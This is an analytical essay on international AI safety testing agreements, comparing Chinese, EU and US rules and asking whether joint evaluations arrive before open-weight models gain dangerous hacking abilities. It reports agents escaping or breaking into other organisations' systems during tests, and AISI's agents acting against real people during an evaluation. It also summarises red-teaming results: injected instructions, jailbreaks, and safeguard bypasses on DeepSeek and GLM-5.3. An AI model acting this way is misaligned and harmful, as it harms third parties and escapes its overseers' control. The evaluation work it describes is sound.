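Chinese law affects few of the companies that give AISI and CAISI access to unreleased models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer services in mainland China. It does apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, whose open-weight models the two institutes can download and test.

China's main rules are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or services offered only abroad. Providers that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. During an inspection, officials can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical help.

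China has also set a pass mark, which AISI and CAISI avoid doing. A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard, required providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer, and could refuse no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should.

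The measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so political answers count as a matter of safety and the test is less precise than its numbers make it look. A shared format for test results would not resolve differences over what counts as safe, because a Chinese inspector and an American one could ask a model the same question about Taiwan, agree on what it answered and still disagree on whether it had passed.

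Experts from the two sides have much more in common on technical risks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has contributors from AISI, the EU AI Office, Alibaba, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, but nobody listed under CAISI. Bengio and colleagues say research on managing AI's risks is often of mutual interest, at least where it doesn't touch on trade secrets. A Chinese-led report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), proposes that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also chairs the EU's scientific panel.

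The same report assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report examined only public documents and cautions against treating the results as a ranking. If most countries cannot collect reports at home, they will have little to exchange under an agreement.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

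CAISI's most detailed published work on Chinese models is its 30 September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it needed no permission from the company or the Chinese government.

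The American models did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. To test security, CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read while doing a task for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

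These results are useful to anyone considering building an agent on R1-0528, but they do not support every conclusion politicians drew from them. CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without any filters the company might use in its own service, while the closed American models were available only through their developers' services, where developers can add filters. This difference matters less to businesses that download the weights, since they would not get DeepSeek's filters either. Some open-source developers objected that the government presented the evaluation as a warning against relying on foreign AI even though it had found no hidden backdoor.

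CAISI's independence is another concern. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the commerce secretary used the results to promote American AI. The results may still be accurate, and because the weights are public, AISI or a university could repeat much of the work. Confirmation by a second institute with no stake in the commercial rivalry would make the findings more convincing. Tests of rivals' open models therefore suit a bilateral agreement, because the partners need no company's consent and can publish more than they could about an unreleased American model.

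They are unlikely to change how DeepSeek builds its next model unless its customers care about the results or the company decides to use them. DeepSeek has no agreement with CAISI that would let staff discuss a flaw, retest a fix and keep the details private until the fix worked, as OpenAI's staff did with AISI.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a different kind of bilateral arrangement after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Beijing calls it the China-US AI dialogue), with a further exchange due by November. The two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

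The new channel could be valuable in an emergency, although it does not reconcile the two countries' laws or give either side access to the other's models. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would want to know quickly whether it was under attack, and the American government would want to be believed when it replied that the agent had escaped. Both would gain from avoiding mistaken retaliation, so they might use the channel honestly even though neither can force the other to. Downs and colleagues' argument about enforcement does not apply here, but it would if one side could gain by hiding an incident, for example because a warning would reveal a secret hacking tool.

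An incident channel also works only if the governments know about the incidents. EU law requires developers to report them, but the EU still learned of some from newspapers. The US federal government relies largely on companies to tell it.

Britain might also be able to pass on warnings. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, that he could imagine the institute sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help to build a biological weapon. Doing so would test the partnership with Washington, since a warning specific enough to be useful might also help Chinese developers to reproduce the capability.

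### The laws side by side

| | EU | California and New York | China | Federal testing by CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaches developers that the institutes test?** | Yes, if they place models on the EU market | Yes, the large American ones | Mainly Chinese developers, for services to the public in mainland China | Those that agree; open-weight models need no agreement |
| **Can compel access to a model?** | Yes, since August 2026, including weights and code | No general right to test | Officials can demand explanations and technical help | No |
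| **Uses the institutes' work?** | Possible through outside evaluation, but recognition is unsettled | Developers must describe their use of outside testers | No formal role for AISI or CAISI | CAISI produces its own findings and has worked with AISI |
| **Possible conflict** | Findings may lead to enforcement; US orders may block access | Federal attempts to override state law | Political content is part of the safety test | White House priorities may come before a partner's |

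### Is there a Brussels effect in AI?

If companies followed EU law everywhere, differences between national laws would matter less, and a testing agreement could rely on European duties even in countries that have none of their own. The evidence that companies do this is mixed, and some of the best evidence comes from older European laws.

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Before restoring the service a month later, OpenAI gave users around the world a setting that kept their conversations out of its training data. It also added a form for objecting to the use of personal data, but only for Europeans. The training setting was probably easy to offer to everyone, and other customers wanted it too.

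Safety plans seem to be stronger evidence of EU influence, because the companies that signed the Code apply much the same plans to models they sell worldwide. The EU may have made the plans more detailed and harder to abandon, but it did not introduce the idea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, 16 companies promised to publish such plans. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares some features with the EU's, which suggests that European law can influence legislatures elsewhere as well as companies.

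Some companies have instead given Europeans a different product or none. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and the licence for its next such models excluded European companies and residents. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Both companies could treat Europe differently because withholding a feature costs much less than training a separate model. They also had a reason to make European regulation look harmful, so their explanations are not conclusive.

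Even inside Europe, compliance has been incomplete. The duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, though some may still have qualified for extra time for older models.

The EU has also postponed part of its AI law. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. The start date for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. European industry and the American government had pressed for lighter rules, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, so the delay is limited evidence about frontier developers. But a company that expects the EU to delay its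 rules has less reason to redesign its products early.

Political pressure could affect the model rules next. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tensions. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is seeking a global agreement on AI and hopes that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make one easier to reach. Such an agreement would be less urgent if European law were already setting the world's rules.

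So far, the effect seems strongest for things that are cheap to provide everywhere once a company has made them, such as a safety plan or a privacy setting. There is no clear case of a developer retraining a frontier model for the whole world because the AI Act required it, but the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so one may still emerge.

### Tables that match two frameworks

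Governments can reduce some of the burden of different rules without changing them, by publishing a table, called a crosswalk, that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one in October 2023 for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. NIST's framework groups AI risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify contains checks and software tests under 11 principles, such as transparency, robustness and human oversight. The crosswalk links each AI Verify item to the related parts of NIST's framework.

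Suppose that a company has to answer 60 questions under one framework and 50 under another, and that 30 questions in the first match 30 in the second. Without a table it prepares 110 answers. With one it can prepare 80, because it reuses 30 of them:

60 + 50 − 30 = 80

This saves about 27% of the work. If only half of the matching answers are good enough to use unchanged, the saving falls to about 14%. The company's lawyers and engineers also don't have to work out the matches themselves, and every other company can use the same table.

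This is a practical form of what Faveri and colleagues call regulatory interoperability, or intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They want it partly to stop companies from choosing the most convenient regulator. They also describe companies that are unsure which standards to follow or whom to hire to check compliance. CEPA similarly warns that developers could face overlapping and confusing evaluation regimes if every government invents its own standards.

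NIST's framework and AI Verify are both voluntary, so Singapore and the United States could match them without giving up any power. A table of matching requirements for the EU's Code and California's law would be more useful to frontier developers, since both call for safety plans and incident reports. The table could show that the same paragraph of a plan addresses both. The Commission could still find the paragraph inadequate after California had accepted it, because a table cannot oblige one authority to accept another's judgment.

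Two frameworks can also use the same words for different tests. Both may require a developer to "evaluate cyber risk", while one tester gives the model a single attempt at 40 public challenges and the other gives it ten attempts in a simulated company network. The institutes would need to match these details too before they could compare the results. CAISI made a start by using a British scheme to classify its hacking challenges.

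Someone also has to keep the table up to date. If each framework changes once a year, at different times, the table needs updating twice a year, and frontier tests change more often. Two institutes with a standing agreement are well placed to maintain it because their staff already know why each test is designed as it is. The work would require no new law and no access to unreleased models. The institutes still could not resolve disagreements about values, such as the one over DeepSeek's political answers, or about how much risk a government should accept.

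## Whether the agreements arrive early enough

Everything the institutes make together goes out of date, including tables of matching requirements. A shared test is useful only if it is ready in time for developers to act on the result or for possible victims to prepare.

An agreement may arrive early enough to make a popular chatbot safer but too late to keep its most dangerous abilities from becoming widely available. However many people use a closed model, its developer still runs it and can fix it for all of them at once. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, nobody can fix every copy.

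### How widely people use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. Roughly a third of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft estimated that about one in six people worldwide used it in the second half of that year. Its estimates for working-age people were 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States.

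These surveys count a firm with only one AI tool as a user, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone depends on AI. Microsoft sells AI and bases its estimate partly on data from its own products.

Use of open-weight models is harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose models less than a year old. But one company may download the same model many times, and a single copy may serve thousands of people.

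Britain and the United States signed their memorandum 16 months after the launch of ChatGPT, too late to protect its first users. But most European firms still did not use AI in 2025, so a flaw that the institutes found in 2024 could have affected many more people later. Repairing a closed model becomes more valuable as more people use it.

Wide use also makes drastic action harder. If hospitals have built their record-keeping around a model, its developer will be reluctant to withdraw it over a risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

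### How long the agreements took

The table gives the delays in days. Some run from the signing of an agreement and others from the appearance of a model.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit ends, 2 November 2023 | UK-US memorandum, 1 April 2024 | 151 |
| UK-US memorandum, 1 April 2024 | First joint report on an unreleased model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 19 November 2024 | 232 |
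| First joint report, 19 November 2024 | Second joint report (o1), 18 December 2024 | 29 |
| UK-Canada partnership, 20 May 2024 | Renewal, 13 October 2026, with no joint test result announced | 876 |
| US-UK technology deal, 18 September 2025 | Joint report on Kimi K3, 23 July 2026 | 308 |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April 2026 | AISI's findings, 13 April 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 released, 16 July 2026 | Joint report on Kimi K3, 23 July 2026 | 7 |

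MLex confirms that the two institutes first shared results of this kind in the November 2024 report. Anthropic had a shorter wait than the 232 days, because it received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, 204 days after the signing.

The other agreements have produced few public results. Britain, Singapore and the United States tested Llama 3.1 together in October and November 2024, but the test began before Britain and Singapore signed their memorandum, so the memorandum can't have caused it. The agreements with Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the one between the EU and Singapore, appear to have led to no published joint model tests, though the institutes may have done useful work in private.

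It is also unclear which agreement led to the report on Kimi K3. The technology deal had only partly resumed by then, and the institutes could have done the same work under the 2024 memorandum.

### What happens to AI in 232 days

One way to judge a delay is by how much longer the tasks that AI can complete became in the meantime. METR, the non-profit testing organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task is:

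p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and somewhat faster since 2024. With a doubling time of d days, the number of doublings in a delay of D days is D / d:

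232 / 207 = 1.1 doublings

232 / 122 = 1.9 doublings

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 207 days, which is close to METR's long-run estimate, it would have grown to about 2.2 times its original value between the signing of the memorandum and the first joint report. With a doubling time of four months, it would have grown to about 3.7 times. In the seven days that the institutes needed for Kimi K3, it would have grown by 2 to 4%.

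These results depend on the choice of tasks and starting year. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, and few of them are very long, so the estimates are least certain for the best models. A 50% success rate is also low for most practical purposes, and the horizon is much shorter if a user needs the model to succeed nine times out of ten. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

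The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking in November 2025 and shortened it to 4.7 months the following February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not tell at the time whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. By December it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

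AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the models it was meant to challenge could have doubled their time horizon during that period. They solved the test the first time AISI used it. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer."

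### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

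AISI looked for an older closed model that performed about as well as the new open one and counted the months between their releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. In "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, in November 2025.

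AISI considers the seven-month figure the weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulations than short tasks. A model may also stall in a simulation because it loses track of a long plan, even though it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap. It tested only hacking, so the estimate should not be applied to biological weapons.

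A model's price matters as well as its ability. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the gap in general ability as well as in hacking. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

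Three organisations have assessed GLM-5.3, the successor that Z.ai released in August 2026, and got different results. CAISI placed it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to measure the gap in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous.

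| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

When models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. According to Fakti, AISI thinks open-weight models may match the performance on Zero Energy in 2027.

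### The argument that agreements come too late

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments. The case against relying on agreements turns this worry into an argument:

1. Institutes need months to agree on a new test and build it.
2. The leading models improve so much in those months that the test is out of date when it is ready.
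3. Open-weight models gain the same abilities a few months after the leading models do.
4. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or keep safeguards on every copy.
5. A joint result therefore arrives after the last moment at which it could have prevented the danger.

David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early critics in Britain worried mostly about the dust it raised from untarred roads, and few could have foreseen how thoroughly people would rebuild cities around it.

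Open-weight AI makes the dilemma worse because most control over a model disappears on the day the developer publishes its weights, whereas regulating cars gradually became harder.

The claim about building tests holds for new tests. Zero Energy took five months, even though AISI designed it without having to agree on every detail with a foreign partner. But the institutes needed a week for Kimi K3, using "The Last Ones", which already existed, and a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University.

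A test that the leading models have outgrown can still be useful for the models behind them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in April 2026. By late July, four closed models on general release had completed it, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had managed it once in ten attempts. AISI could no longer learn much about the frontier from this test, but it was the right one for finding out when a known danger had reached open-weight models. Zero Energy could serve the same purpose in 2027.

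There is good evidence that open-weight developers catch up within months in hacking ability. The evidence is much weaker for biological weapons, where the institutes keep most of their findings secret. Governments should be cautious about assuming that every dangerous ability spreads at the same speed.

The strongest part of the argument is that nobody can recall a published model. AISI calls the risk of misuse from a model with dangerous hacking abilities "persistent and irreversible" once its weights are public. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and attackers who have the weights can often remove the safeguards altogether. The American arrangements for reviewing new models do little about this because the voluntary review leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier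 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The conclusion still goes too far because it rests on the assumptions that the institutes must start from the signing of the agreement for every test and that a result is useful only if it stops an ability from spreading.

### Slow to sign, quick to use

Supporters of standing agreements can reply that the 232 days before the first joint report were mostly spent getting started. The institutes had to hire people, build software and learn each other's ways of working. They published their second joint report 29 days after the first, and their report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did.

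For defenders, what matters is how long they have between a warning about a closed model and the arrival of an open-weight model with the same ability. If L is the lag and R is the number of days from the closed model's release to the institutes' report, then:

Warning time = L − R

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the open-weight model arrives 122 to 213 days after the first model's release. The first joint report appeared 28 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, and a report at that speed would give defenders 94 to 185 days before the open-weight model arrives. A report after seven days, as with Kimi K3, would give them 115 to 206 days. If the institutes had to negotiate a new agreement for every model and took 232 days each time, the warning would come after the open-weight model even with the longest lag.

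Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gives some idea of what defenders can do with this time. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations selected for access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similarly capable models became widely available. However, someone still has to write a repair for each vulnerability, and every user has to install it.

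A security fix can itself help attackers if it becomes public before it reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A warning from the institutes therefore helps much less if a company takes weeks to deliver an update. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helps organisations defend their networks, now urges them to repair vulnerabilities within hours.

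The institutes' speed is also weaker evidence for the agreement than it seems. Working alone, AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after the model was announced, a day faster than the two institutes managed with Kimi K3. Anthropic had given AISI access, and AISI may have started testing before the announcement, so the six days do not show how long the testing took. Still, a permanent institute with its own tests can evidently be quick without a partner.

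The partner adds a wider range of tests and may be able to fill in when one institute cannot work. AISI had paused its riskiest hacking evaluations when CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Neither institute has said that this was planned, but the public benefited from one of them still testing. The White House's reported request that month shows how the arrangement can also fail, because an institute cannot test quickly without access.

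Signing an agreement also does not by itself enable institutes to work together quickly. Britain and Canada had been partners for 876 days when they announced that they were still "exploring" coordinated evaluations. The British and American institutes have practised together on real models, which probably matters more than the date of their memorandum.

#### Closed models already on sale

Testing a closed model after its release can still improve it. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a newer version of ChatGPT, according to The New York Times. They pass such findings on to OpenAI so that it can strengthen its safeguards.

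These repairs protect only users of that developer's service and the people those users might attack. Criminals could also have found the same flaw before it was repaired. But the test shortens the time they have to do so, and everyone gets the repair without installing anything, so the "too late" argument is mostly wrong for this kind of model.

#### Models about to become open

The best time to test an open-weight model is before its weights are published, and the Kimi K3 report came out in that period. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the model, had already put it online and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the report. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks, and it records no change by Moonshot in response. Four days was very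 little time to retrain the model, but it was enough to postpone publication.

Working this fast limited the testing. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests. They based their estimate of its overall ability on the Carnegie Mellon tasks alone, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. They could still say with some confidence that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, so defenders could reasonably conclude that they had more time.

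A developer can postpone a release even without an agreement with the institutes. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. It does not connect the delay to any government institute, and the safeguards were still weak. But a two-week delay gives a company time to read a report that took one week to write. Britain and the United States could offer Chinese developers such a report before they release the weights, though the US government might not want to help a competitor improve its product.

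Once a model's weights are public, another test can still give defenders warning, but it cannot restrain the capability. The argument that agreements come too late is therefore right when the aim is restraint.

#### Models used only inside a company

Developers use new models internally before selling them. Staff may give a model access to the company's code and let it work for hours with little supervision. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, before any customer was involved. An institute that receives a model shortly before launch is too late to address the risks from this internal use and testing.

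The agreements do not cover access to models still in development. The published terms of the 2024 memorandum include a promise to test a publicly accessible model, and NIST said the institutes had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a "limited period" before its release. The institutes would have to arrange earlier access with the developers, who may resist because an unfinished model reveals more about their methods.

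Earlier access would also give defenders more warning, because the lag of open-weight models is usually counted from the closed model's release. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it five months after the release. An institute that tests the model from its first internal use can give defenders up to seven months' warning, compared with at most five if it has to wait for the release.

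This would bring its own risks. AISI's agents acted against real people during one of its own evaluations in 2026, and an early model with few safeguards would be harder to contain than a finished one. The institutes would need secure test environments before they asked for such models. They would also need to agree with each developer on which event sets the timing, since a company can delay a launch while its staff use the model every day.
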